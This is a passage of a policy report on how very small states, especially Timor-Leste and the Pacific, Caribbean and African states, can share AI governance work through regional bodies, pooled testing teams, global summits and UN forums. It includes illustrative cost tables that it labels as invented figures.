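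Recent priorities suggest that safety may have to wait. The main AI text planned for the leaders' summit in November 2026 was about helping small businesses use AI. Singapore, the next chair, wants wider AI adoption and shared AI tools for the region's firms (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). Indonesia has meanwhile called for a common framework on AI governance and warned that unequal access could widen existing gaps (Awani, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama*, 2026).

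Attending the meetings is a serious burden. The ministers' January statement lists working groups on AI, data, submarine cables and online scams, and supports a fifth on telecommunications infrastructure. It also covers 17 new projects and ten digital work plans for 2026 with outside partners. At least six of the plans include work on AI: those with Japan, South Korea, the United States, Russia, the European Union and the World Bank. If the five groups each met three times a year, and each meeting took a week including preparation and travel, an official attending them all would spend 15 weeks a year on them.

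Defenders of these meetings can reply that without them, Timor-Leste would have to approach each partner alone, and it could hardly negotiate ten digital work plans by itself. This is true only of the plans it uses. It could rely on a larger neighbour to report back on the rest and save its own officials for the few groups that affect it most. These include the working group on AI, since the network will support it, and the group on scams.

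Members also have to sort through offers from ASEAN's partners. In January 2026, ASEAN and Japan issued a joint statement on safe AI that covers training, infrastructure and governance. In November, Australia's prime minister announced a digital cooperation package at the ASEAN summit and set out to promote his country's AI safety standards, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). If both partners advised Timor-Leste on the same subject, its new interministerial committee would have to reconcile their standards.

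### Help with incidents

For a very small state, the most useful part of ASEAN's digital work may be its regional CERT, which isn't specific to AI. It lets national response teams share warnings about cyberattacks and take part in joint exercises and training. A warning about a flaw that an AI agent has exploited elsewhere would be more useful to a four-person team than another set of principles. Two regional centres, run with Japan and Singapore, also train cybersecurity staff.

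The ministers' statement reports that all member states have been on the warning platform since May 2025. Timor-Leste was not a member then, so "all" may mean the other ten. Timor-Leste's delegation could ask whether its response team is connected when the digital ministers next meet, in Brunei in January 2027. If it isn't, adding it would probably be much quicker than opening the safety network.

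## How do the Pacific, the Caribbean and Africa pool their efforts?

Like ASEAN, these three regions have so far mostly produced shared documents. Pacific leaders endorsed AI principles in 2026, a Caribbean task force finished its recommendations that July, and the African Union has had a continental strategy since 2024. None of the three appears to have a permanent regional team that tests AI systems, or a regional body with power over them. Very small states have cooperated much more closely in telecommunications, where five Eastern Caribbean countries have shared a regulator, the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL), since 2000.

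### What states can share

Governments can pool principles, training, experts or regulation. The more a ministry gets from pooling, the more it usually has to give up.

| What states share | What a small ministry gets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Wording to copy into its own rules | Almost nothing |
| Training | Better-informed staff, until they leave | Staff time |
| Experts | Someone to test a system before it buys | Money, and some access to its records |
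| A regulator | Rules and decisions it could not produce alone | Some control over its own policy |

If a social affairs ministry were about to buy the benefits system from the earlier examples, its officials could cite a sentence on human oversight from regional principles. After a regional course, they might know to ask for the system's error rate. A shared expert could measure that rate on past claims, and a shared regulator might be able to stop the purchase if the rate was too high.

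### The Pacific's first common position

The Pacific Islands Forum has 18 members, from Niue, with fewer than 2,000 people, to Australia. Timor-Leste is only an observer, so the Forum's AI principles do not cover it. The region's ICT ministers laid the groundwork in 2023 by signing the Lagatoi Declaration, a shared approach to digital infrastructure and governance (UNDP, *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future*, 2026). But East Asia Forum's *Pacific island nations must reboot regional AI leadership* pointed out that the region still had no clear AI strategy.

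On 11 June 2026 Papua New Guinea's acting ICT minister said that his country and Australia wanted to advance the principles with the Forum's other members (PNG Government, 2026). ICT ministers adopted them in Port Moresby on 23 July. Foreign ministers backed them in August, and leaders meeting in Palau endorsed them around the start of September as the Pacific's first collective position on AI.

The full text of the principles does not appear to be public, but the leaders' communiqué, which Ligaiula (2026) summarises, gives their main concerns. The right-hand column of the table below lists what a governance framework would have to settle before a ministry could apply each one.

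| Leaders' concern | What a framework would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Meaningful human oversight | Which decisions an official must approve |
| Transparency and accountability | Who explains a refusal, and who answers for mistakes |
| Safety | Which tests a system must pass before use |
| Pacific languages, cultures and traditional knowledge | Who can agree to its use in training a model |
| Digital sovereignty, skills and capacity | Where data may go, and which work the government must be able to do itself |
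| Narrower inequalities | How people without internet access apply and appeal |
| Energy use and environmental effects | What the owners of data centres must report |

Most of these ideas also appear in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. The most distinctively Pacific one is the protection of traditional knowledge. UNDP's regional director, Kanni Wignaraja, and its head in Fiji, Munkhtuya Altangerel, write that Pacific communities hold much of their knowledge of navigation, weather and land collectively and pass it on by word of mouth. Some of it is sacred, and they deliberately never write it down. Ordinary privacy law does little to protect this knowledge, because it lets individuals consent to the use of their own data, while a navigation chant may belong to a whole family or island. A workable rule on group consent would be useful well beyond the Pacific.

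There are two reasons for caution about the leaders' endorsement. Devpolicy Blog's *Affirmed, noted, endorsed* (2026) counts 38 uses of "reaffirmed" in the communiqué and only one of "tasked". Six of the 18 leaders were also absent, according to Islands Business' *Forum outcomes highlight “complex and challenging strategic environment”*. The AI decision is still firmer than a reaffirmation, because it set a next step and a date. The leaders agreed that the principles should guide a Pacific AI Governance Framework, which they will consider when they meet in New Zealand in 2027.

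Foreign ministers want officials to test and adapt the principles first, according to PINA (2026). Nobody has said publicly who will do the testing, or whether the framework will contain anything binding. One simple test would be to give a purchasing officer in Tuvalu and one in Fiji the draft and the same supplier's offer. If neither can tell from the draft whether to sign, the draft needs more detail.

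### Borrowed experts for six governments

The Pacific already has temporary shared experts. Standards Australia's *Responsible Adoption of AI in the Pacific* describes a project for Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu that runs from June 2026 to March 2027. Its staff will assess how ready each government is, write a guidance paper for each country, and produce templates for managing risk and buying AI. They will then test the drafts with officials at a workshop in each country.

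Australia is paying about A$420,000 for this work, according to the Australian High Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkits for the Pacific* (2026). Split evenly, that is A$70,000 per country, which would cover a few months of a consultant's time. That is a reasonable budget for writing a purchasing template but far too little to keep a tester on call.

The project's timing and membership are less helpful. Forum leaders usually meet in August or September, so the project will probably end several months before they consider the regional framework. The smallest participant is Tonga, which has about 100,000 people. Nauru, Tuvalu, Palau and Niue are not taking part, though they have even fewer officials to adapt a template. The Forum could ask Standards Australia to let all 18 members copy the templates, and could send someone to help the smallest members fill them in.

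In *Bridging the divide*, Hua (2025) proposed a regional facility as a more lasting arrangement. It would provide technical expertise and policy advice and help governments find partners, and it would resemble the team in the calculation below. The Forum's leaders have not announced such a facility.

The Pacific could handle AI incidents through an existing body, the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network (PaCSON), which connects governments' cybersecurity staff. In July 2026, Papua New Guinea's ICT minister, Robert Naguri, asked PaCSON to help with the harms of social media, according to the PNG Government (2026). That is a large new subject for a network of busy people, whereas relaying an AI company's warning to the right person in Nauru would be much closer to its normal work.

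### Recommendations in the Caribbean

The Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), an intergovernmental body based in Trinidad, is the main author of regional AI policy in the Caribbean. It works alongside the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the region's main political and economic bloc. CTU (2025) announced a Caribbean AI Task Force in July 2025, and ministers approved its one-year mandate in October. More than 35 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part. The task force published its final report, *Toward Harmonized AI Policies and Recommendations for the Caribbean* (2026), in July 2026, within the deadline.

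The task force was only asked to develop recommendations, and CARICOM's leaders do not appear to have adopted them so far, although the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future* makes the framework sound like a decision by governments. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the CTU was still stressing the need for a structured regional framework at the forum where the task force's report came out. The task force itself identified a "coordination and implementation gap".

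In earlier slides, the Caribbean AI Task Force (2025) called CARICOM the only comparable bloc without a collective AI instrument. This was slightly unfair, since CARICOM had adopted a declaration on autonomous weapons in 2023, and the comparison left out the Pacific, which had no AI principles at the time either. The task force made a stronger point about staffing when it recommended shared oversight bodies that would pool regulatory talent across states.

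The many posts held by the task force's chair, Craig Ramlal, show how scarce that talent is. He also directs an AI centre at the University of the West Indies in Trinidad. According to UWI St. Augustine, he sits on CARICOM's security strategy committee, advises the regional examinations council, and is an expert for a joint UNDP and CARICOM AI programme that runs from 2026 to 2030. He has also served on the UN's AI advisory body. Having one person in so many roles probably helps the region's institutions agree with each other, but his departure would weaken several of them.

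UNESCO supported a Caribbean AI policy roadmap in 2021, and it was updated in 2024 after wide consultation, according to ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. But a December 2024 study by the Caribbean Examinations Council (CXC) found that about 70 percent of Caribbean nations had no official AI policies or structures. The roadmap may have helped the other 30 percent, but it clearly wasn't enough by itself.

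UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Forum for Small Island Digital States (AI for SIDS 2.0)* (2025) reports that four online training sessions between February and June 2025 drew over 1,200 registrants from more than 20 countries. Participants liked the sessions, which led to the idea of a regional network of AI labs. UNDP does not report how many registrants attended all four sessions, or whether any ministry later changed how it buys or uses AI.

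The Caribbean's most concrete regional AI rules come from the CXC, which sets school-leaving exams for many of the region's countries and territories. Campbell reports that it wrote standards for the use of AI in coursework submitted from 2026. Pupils in Grenada and Guyana can therefore follow the same rules even if neither country has an AI policy. The CXC didn't need a new treaty because governments had already given it authority over exams. Other shared institutions could do the same. For example, the Eastern Caribbean's common central bank could ask the banks it supervises to list the AI systems they use to refuse loans.

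### A strategy for 55 African states

African Union (AU) ministers endorsed the non-binding Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It covers AI's benefits and risks, skills, investment and cooperation. In the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, members are supposed to write national strategies and set up governance bodies. Larger projects come later. Seven AU members that also belong to the UN have fewer than 1.5 million people: Cabo Verde, Comoros, Djibouti, Eswatini, Mauritius, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Seychelles. For them, the strategy is mainly useful as a list of topics for a national plan and a text to cite when they ask donors for money.

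There is little evidence that the African Union's smallest members have used its AI strategy. Mauritius published its own in 2018, six years before the AU did. São Tomé and Príncipe still scored zero for policy capacity in Oxford Insights' 2025 index, more than a year after the AU endorsed its strategy. The index rewards published documents, however, so it may miss early work.

The AU's record with binding texts suggests that an AI treaty would be slow to take effect. The AU adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications and came into force only in June 2023. The countries that ratified it included small members such as Mauritius and Cabo Verde. An AI treaty that took nine years would probably be out of date by the time it came into force.

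Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African governments based in Rwanda, is more practical. It published an AI blueprint in 2021, runs a digital academy that trains officials, and announced an Africa AI Council in 2025. Small governments can send staff to the academy's courses instead of running their own. But neither the academy nor the council tests AI systems, and Smart Africa has no power to stop a faulty one in Comoros or Seychelles. There is also no good public evidence of what officials from the smallest states did differently after a course.

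### One telecoms regulator for five countries

ECTEL's members are Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Together they have about half a million people. They signed its treaty in May 2000, when Cable & Wireless dominated their telephone services under exclusive licences.

A council of ministers from the five countries sets common policy, and ECTEL's staff in Saint Lucia draft regulations, assess licence applications and plan the use of radio frequencies. This gives the countries expertise that five separate regulators would struggle to afford. Each country keeps a small national commission that deals with companies and complaints, and its own minister grants the main licences, so each government can still refuse ECTEL's advice.

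A World Bank project helped set up ECTEL, and fees from telecoms companies now pay for most of its work. Those fees are probably why ECTEL has kept going for two decades since its first donor's support ended.

ECTEL's early record is good. Its five member governments negotiated jointly with Cable & Wireless, which gave up its exclusive rights in 2001, and rival mobile companies arrived within a few years. Mobile competition was spreading across the Caribbean at the time, so ECTEL does not deserve all the credit. Its later record is more mixed. In 2015 Cable & Wireless bought Columbus, its main rival for fixed lines in several of the five countries, despite regional regulators' concerns about competition. ECTEL also drafted a new electronic communications law to replace its members' older acts, but each parliament had to pass it separately, and some took many years.

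An AI regulator could copy this division of labour. Regional staff would test systems and recommend conditions, and a national official would decide. Two advantages would be harder to copy. The five governments already shared a currency, a central bank and a supreme court, so they were used to common institutions in a way Pacific governments are not. The telecoms regulator also gets income and leverage from the licences that companies need to use radio frequencies, but no company needs a licence to sell a chatbot to a ministry.

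### What happened to earlier model laws

Regional bodies have tried before to save small states the work of drafting. From 2008 to 2013 the ITU and the European Commission ran projects that wrote model policies and laws on subjects such as cybercrime, privacy and electronic transactions. HIPCAR covered 15 Caribbean countries, ICB4PAC covered 15 in the Pacific, including Timor-Leste, and a third project covered sub-Saharan Africa.

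The texts did not lead to quick or uniform laws. Vanuatu and Kiribati passed cybercrime acts only in 2021, eight years after the Pacific project ended, and Timor-Leste still has none. When Barbados and Jamaica passed data protection laws in 2019 and 2020, they mostly followed the European Union's newer regulation.

The fullest critical evaluation is a 2014 discussion paper for the Council of Europe, in which the lawyer Zahid Jamil compared the cybercrime texts with the Budapest Convention, then the main international treaty on cybercrime. He found gaps and departures that could make it harder for a country using the texts to cooperate with the treaty's members. The convention is a Council of Europe treaty, so the organization had an interest in the result, but readers can check his clause-by-clause comparison against the texts.

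Model laws may still have been useful, since we don't know how many clauses drafters borrowed without saying so. The projects' main weakness was probably that they ended. A model AI law would need someone to revise it when the technology changes and to work with a parliamentary drafter in each country. Without that support, governments will most likely copy the newest law from a large power.

### One testing team for ten states

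To estimate how much work a permanent shared team would save, suppose ten small states each buy three high-risk AI systems a year. Testing each system takes 40 working days, of which 25 go on work that is the same everywhere, such as reading the supplier's documents and checking security, and 15 go on local cases, language and law. Because neighbours often buy from the same suppliers, the 30 purchases involve only 12 different products.

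A proper test needs four kinds of specialist: an AI tester, a security engineer, a data analyst and a contracts lawyer. Working alone, each state would hire one of each, at $50,000 a year per person. A shared team would have two of each, so that one resignation doesn't stop the work, and would pay double to attract them. It would also spend $40,000 per state on visits and a half-time local contact. These figures are invented for illustration.

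| | Ten separate teams | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing a year | 30 × 40 = 1,200 | 12 × 25 + 30 × 15 = 750 |
| Specialists | 40 | 8 |
| Working days available, at 200 per person | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Share of time spent on tests | 15% | 47% |
| Salaries | $2 million | $800,000 |
| Visits and local contacts | None | $400,000 |
| Yearly cost per state | $200,000 | $120,000 |

The shared team costs 40 percent less and has 850 days left over for incidents, training and retests after updates. When it finds a fault in one country, it warns every other country that uses the same product.

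But a government would have little reason to employ four specialists who were busy only 15 percent of the time, and would more likely hire consultants. At $1,000 a day, 40 days of testing on each of three systems would cost $120,000, the same as the government's share of the team's cost. The case for the team therefore depends less on the price of the tests than on its spare days, its independence from suppliers, and whether its members retain what they learn from year to year.

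The saving also depends on how many states remain members. If only five stayed, each would pay $160,000 for salaries and $40,000 for visits and contacts, a total of $200,000, which is what its own team would cost. A founding agreement should probably require members to give a year or two of notice before leaving.

### Who hosts, who pays and who sees the data

The government that hosts a regional body often gains influence over it. Trinidad and Tobago is home to the CTU, hosted the forum that launched the task force's report, and supplied the task force's chair. Its minister for AI is also the CTU's president, according to UWI St. Augustine. In the Pacific, Papua New Guinea chaired and hosted the ICT ministers' meeting that adopted the principles. It also convened that week's cybersecurity events with Australia and the United States, according to the Australian High Commission's *Digital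 Transformation Summit and Pacific Cyber Week kicks off in Port Moresby* (2026).

This doesn't prove that either host, or Australia, dictated the content. Somebody has to organise the meeting and write the first draft, and many regional projects fail because nobody volunteers. Australia is a full member of the Forum, and the emphasis on digital sovereignty fits Papua New Guinea's plans at least as well as Australia's. Comparing the first draft with the final text would show what other members changed, but neither appears to be public. The host of a testing team might get its systems tested first or hear about faults before anyone else. Members could prevent much of this by publishing the testing queue and sending each warning to all of them at the same time.

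Contributions are harder to settle. Equal shares of $120,000 would cost Tuvalu about $11 per person and Fiji about 13 cents. If the ten states instead split half the bill equally and half by the size of their economies, a member with half the group's output would pay $360,000, although it could hire its own team for $200,000. If its share were capped at $200,000, the other nine would pay about $111,000 each, only about $9,000 less than under equal shares.

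Pacific governments have accepted very unequal contributions in other areas. At the Palau summit, partners and members pledged $20.5 million to the Pacific Resilience Facility, a regional fund for climate projects. Britain pledged $14 million, Papua New Guinea $4.5 million and the Marshall Islands $1 million. The Marshallese pledge is about $25 per inhabitant, while Papua New Guinea's is less than 45 cents. But over two-thirds of the total was pledged by Britain, which is outside the region and may have other priorities in five years.

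Relying on donors has already caused problems in the Pacific. Biometric Update's *Pacific Island countries face fragile digital transformation push* summarises a Carnegie report which found that foreign governments pay for digital infrastructure but often neglect maintenance and local skills, while trained staff move to Australia and New Zealand. A well-paid regional team could add to the loss of national staff by hiring the best official from each member. Charging suppliers a fee could reduce the reliance on donors. If the 30 contracts were worth $200,000 each, a five percent fee would raise $300,000 a year for the ten governments, a quarter of the team's budget, though suppliers would probably add some of the fee to their prices.

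Governments may also refuse to let outsiders see their records. Papua New Guinea plans "sovereign data governance", a national register of AI systems and its own AI law, according to Digital Watch's *Papua New Guinea plans AI framework centred on data sovereignty and legislation*. But a shared team can't measure how often claims are wrongly refused without seeing real ones. Removing names gives little protection in a small place, because "widow, 43, four children" is enough to identify someone on an island of 300 people.

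The team's analyst could instead bring the test program to the ministry, run it on the ministry's own computer with a local official present, and take away only the error rates. For very small islands, even error rates could reveal a single family's case, so the analyst should combine several years of results before sharing them. This approach is slower than sending files to a regional office and is one reason the calculation includes three visits to each country a year.

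## What do global summits, the UN and small-state forums offer?

Very small states have gained many more seats in global AI forums since 2023, but those seats have brought little staff, money or computing power. None of the 40 countries the World Bank classes as small states attended the first AI summit in 2023, while 12 endorsed the outcome of the fourth in February 2026. Since July 2026, every UN member can also join a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Timor-Leste did not endorse any of the four main summit texts, and there is no public sign that it attended a summit.

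### Who came to the summits

Britain deliberately limited the size of the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. One of its planners, Matt Clifford, wrote that the size of the venue and the wish for a focused meeting kept it to about 100 attendees, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 27 foreign governments and 40 companies and other industry bodies. The smallest countries on it, Ireland and New Zealand, have just over five million people each.

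The group hardly changed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024).

The next two hosts invited far more countries. Participants from over 100 countries went to Paris in February 2025, and Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists 57 different states that signed the outcome (Estonia appears twice). About 118 countries took part in New Delhi a year later, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

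| Summit | States that endorsed the main text | World Bank small states among them | Small island developing states (SIDS) among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | None | Singapore |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | None | Singapore |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 | Cyprus, Djibouti, Estonia, Malta | Singapore |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Bhutan, Cyprus, Estonia, Fiji, Guyana, Iceland, Maldives, Malta, Mauritius, Seychelles, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | Nine, including Singapore and Cuba |

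Small states also sent senior people to New Delhi. *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India, Colombo, 2026) lists the leaders India expected from 20 countries, six of which have fewer than 1.5 million people: Bhutan, Estonia, Guyana, Liechtenstein, Mauritius and Seychelles. Several of these six are India's neighbours or old partners, so part of the increase may be due to the host and might not last. Fiji was the only Pacific island state to endorse the declaration.

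Timor-Leste is not on the list of countries that endorsed the declaration, and neither are Montenegro, Kosovo and South Sudan. A Timorese official may still have attended, because roughly 28 countries took part without endorsing it. But no Timorese leader was on India's list and news reports mention no delegation, so Timor-Leste was probably absent or sent only a diplomat. Six of ASEAN's eleven members did not endorse the declaration, including Timor-Leste, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam.

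Timor-Leste could probably still sign the New Delhi Declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the days after the summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Signing would take little more than a letter, but the benefit would also be small.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. This should suit small states, since many of them, including Timor-Leste, already have diplomats at the UN's offices there. The preparatory working groups may be a better use of those diplomats' time than the summit itself. Officials settle most of a summit's wording before the leaders arrive, so a government that first sees the text in Geneva will have little chance to change it. The Maldives joined the groups that prepared the New Delhi summit, according to The Press (2026).

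### The subject changed with the guests

Bhatia (2026) recalls in *Message from Ambassador of India to Brazil, Shri Dinesh Bhatia* that the summits began by focusing on "frontier risks". In Seoul, ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose "severe risks", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In Paris, the first priority was to make AI more accessible and so reduce digital divides. Safety got one short paragraph, in which participants praised the two earlier summits and promised more work on false information and transparency.

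By the New Delhi summit, safety had almost disappeared from the declaration. The text covers skills, science, energy use, economic growth and access to AI, but never uses the words "safety" or "risk". Its passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all supported the declaration, perhaps because it required so little of them. The United States and Britain had declined to sign the one in Paris.

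The new agenda was closer to what many small governments want from AI. For example, Trinidad and Tobago's minister for AI, Dominic Smith, used the New Delhi summit to talk with India about digital public services, secure infrastructure and control over data, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TT strengthens AI partnership with India* (2026). A summit on dangerous model capabilities would have been less useful to him. But he could have had these talks on an ordinary visit to India.

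France and India chose both the guests and the agenda, so it isn't established that the change of subject drew small states in, or that their attendance led to the change. No host has yet tried inviting Tuvalu to a meeting about frontier risks, although it would be possible.

The harm to safety work is real but easy to exaggerate. The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI safety, and the Seoul summit led to a network of safety institutes and to promises from 16 companies to publish how they would handle severe risks. The report and the network have continued without much help from later summits. But governments lost a regular occasion for ministers to press the companies to go further.

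Small states also lost out. When the Medicare breach happened four months after the New Delhi summit, no summit had created a duty to notify governments of such break-ins. Small states need that duty at least as much as large ones do, and a summit with the companies present and safety on the agenda was the obvious place to ask for it. The split between development and safety is therefore a poor guide to how the interests of small and large states differ.

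At the New Delhi summit, several AI companies voluntarily committed to share data on how people use AI and to strengthen their tests across languages and cultures. The testing commitment could improve safety in small languages. If a company tested its chatbot in Tetum, for example, Timorese users might learn how often it gives dangerous medical advice. But nothing obliges companies to go beyond languages with tens of millions of speakers.

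### What has come of the New Delhi texts?

The New Delhi Declaration is cautiously worded. It uses "voluntary" ten times, and participants "take note" of several new initiatives, which is diplomats' usual way of acknowledging a text without committing to it. One of these initiatives is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources and support local innovation.

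The table suggests what a small ministry could look for in 2027 to find out whether these initiatives have become useful.

| Initiative | Purpose | What a ministry could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Access to basic AI resources | An application form and a price for computing time |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, tests and good practice | A test it can run in its own language |
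| Global AI Impact Commons | Successful uses of AI that others can copy | A project from a country its size, with costs and error rates |
| Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research institutions | A way for its one university to join |
| Playbook on workforce development | Advice on training people for AI | A course its own trainers could teach |

Ten months after the summit, Shareef, the former Maldivian minister, found "more statements than institutions" in South Asia. He thinks 2027 is the time to test the Charter. His tests include whether a small country can get affordable computing on published terms without depending on a single provider, and whether speakers of languages such as Dhivehi and Dzongkha help build the shared resources for those languages and keep a say in how the resources are used.

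No very small state appears to have announced receiving computing time under the Charter. Ten months is long enough to publish an application form, though too short to build a large computing service.

The science network had a clearer start, with Singapore, India and Canada leading the working group behind it, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The network connects researchers through a shared digital platform, so joining should be cheap. But Timor-Leste needs someone to test a benefits system more urgently than it needs scientific research partners.

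Shareef's complaint is only partly fair to the summit. A declaration signed by 90 countries could never have created a regulator in the Maldives or a budget in Bhutan, and he accepts that this work fell to national governments. The complaint is much stronger against the Charter, because small states cannot provide shared computing power for themselves, while the larger signatories could.

### A seat at the UN, and the fare to Geneva

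The UN has the most open global forums on AI. In August 2025, its General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the rules for both. The Dialogue meets yearly and the Panel summarises research, but neither regulates AI.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave every country "a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. At least 30 of the UN's 193 members therefore sent no delegation.

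At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a government can help chair discussions or send written submissions as well as read out a statement. Before the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, invited member states and others to help chair the thematic discussions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Written submissions are cheaper still because they require no travel. A government could, for example, send two pages on a rule for notifying countries of break-ins. A group of researchers and campaigners sent several submissions during and after the New Delhi summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

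A small government should plan to pay for any delegation it sends from the capital unless a donor offers help. Suppose two officials fly from Dili to Geneva for five days. If flights cost $2,500 per person, and hotels and meals cost $350 a day per person, the trip comes to $8,500, or about two months' pay for one of the specialists in the earlier calculations. Donors sometimes help. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, went to New Delhi with support from an Indian university and its research centre, according to Sequera Buzarquis (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*. But a ministry can't plan a negotiating position around a grant that may arrive a week before the meeting.

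The next session will be in May 2027 in New York, where small states can use the diplomats they already have. The Commonwealth also runs shared offices in New York and Geneva that make it cheaper for its small members to keep a mission there. But the same diplomat may have to cover fisheries, human rights and the UN budget as well as AI. An hour-long video call with the digital ministry before each session would help more than a long briefing paper the diplomat has no time to read.

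A country loses its vote in the General Assembly if it falls two years behind with its UN contributions. On the day the Assembly appointed the Panel, it noted that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 UN members recorded no vote, and they probably included small states whose missions had too many meetings to attend.

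The Dialogue has so far produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Common themes were wider access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, and speakers called for more investment in computing, data, skills and institutions. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for commitments with money and measurable progress attached. A UN advisory body had recommended a global AI fund along with the Panel and the Dialogue, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* points out, but the resolution UN members adopted in 2025 set up only the Panel and the Dialogue.

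American opposition is another limit. The United States voted against the Panel's members and called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's role. Most leading AI companies are American, so the views the UN collects from 163 delegations may have little effect on them. The UN may still be the best place for small states to agree on what they want from those companies.

### Three islanders on the panel

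The Panel has 40 members, who serve until February 2029. Two are nationals of states on the World Bank's list, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Singapore is the only other small island developing state with a member. Latvia, which has under two million people, also has one. The Pacific island states, Timor-Leste, Montenegro, Kosovo and South Sudan have none.

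Two out of 40 underrepresents small states by UN membership but overrepresents them by population. The World Bank's 40 small states make up a fifth of the UN's members and have well under one percent of the world's people.

The Panel's members do not represent their governments. Alvitta Ottley, the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis, is a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, according to The St. Louis American. Her appointment does not make her an AI adviser to her home country, although an official there could reasonably ask her for a short conversation. The UN filled the Panel after an open call for candidates, so small states that want more members in 2029 could start looking for applicants now, including among their citizens abroad.

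The Panel's yearly reports may be more useful to small states than its membership. It presented the first in Geneva in July. The United Nations describes the reports as a way to make complex assessments accessible to every member state. They are valuable to a ministry that has no researchers and otherwise hears about AI mainly from vendors.

However, the Panel reviews existing research and does not test AI systems itself, and there is very little research on small countries. Zulu's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites a UNESCO assessment that found just 13 AI-related publications between 2019 and 2024 from Jamaica, which has twice as many people as Timor-Leste. The Panel can explain what is known about AI-enabled fraud in general, but it cannot report how well a model answers questions in Tetum until somebody has measured it.

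### The playbook for small states

Small states wrote one AI guide largely for themselves. Singapore started the Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS) in October 2022 and later asked all its members what held them back on AI. They cited small markets and a lack of money, data and skilled people. The result was the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore's IMDA published on 22 September 2024. Singapore, Rwanda and 24 other countries contributed, about a quarter of the forum's 108 members.

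The playbook's four chapters cover skills and infrastructure, uses of AI, trust, and international partnerships. The best parts are specific enough to copy. In Rwanda, which had about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, a chatbot gives call-centre nurses questions that help them identify urgent cases. Another government could adapt New Zealand's July 2023 interim guidance for officials on generative AI in a few days. The playbook also directs readers to two free sets of testing tools from Singapore, AI Verify for older kinds of AI and Project Moonshot for generative AI.

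A ministry about to buy a benefits system would find less to use in the playbook, which has no advice on contracts, no budgets and no account of a failed project. It covers false answers, bias, misinformation and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. Its examples come from ten states. Malta is the smallest, and none is a Pacific or Caribbean island. The only text from TIC Timor is a short statement about AI's potential in fields such as farming and health.

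IMDA planned to update the playbook periodically, but no second edition appears to have come out. The original dates from before AI agents broke into government websites, so a new edition should at least explain how to receive a warning from an AI company and what to do in the hour after it arrives.

It's also unclear whether any ministry has changed a policy or a contract because of the playbook. One discouraging sign is that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists toolkits tailored to small states among the proposals that participants made in its discussions. Either they didn't know that such a guide already existed, or it had not met their needs. Costa Rica, one of the playbook's contributors, told the ITU that it had developed another toolkit to share with its neighbours, which it based on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

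Digital FOSS also runs one-week courses in Singapore for senior and mid-level officials, and more than 25 countries had taken part by September 2024. These courses may have done more good than the book, because officials meet counterparts they can consult later. An official in Fiji, for example, could ask one in Estonia about a supplier's offer that looks strange.

### Safety institutes and China's offer

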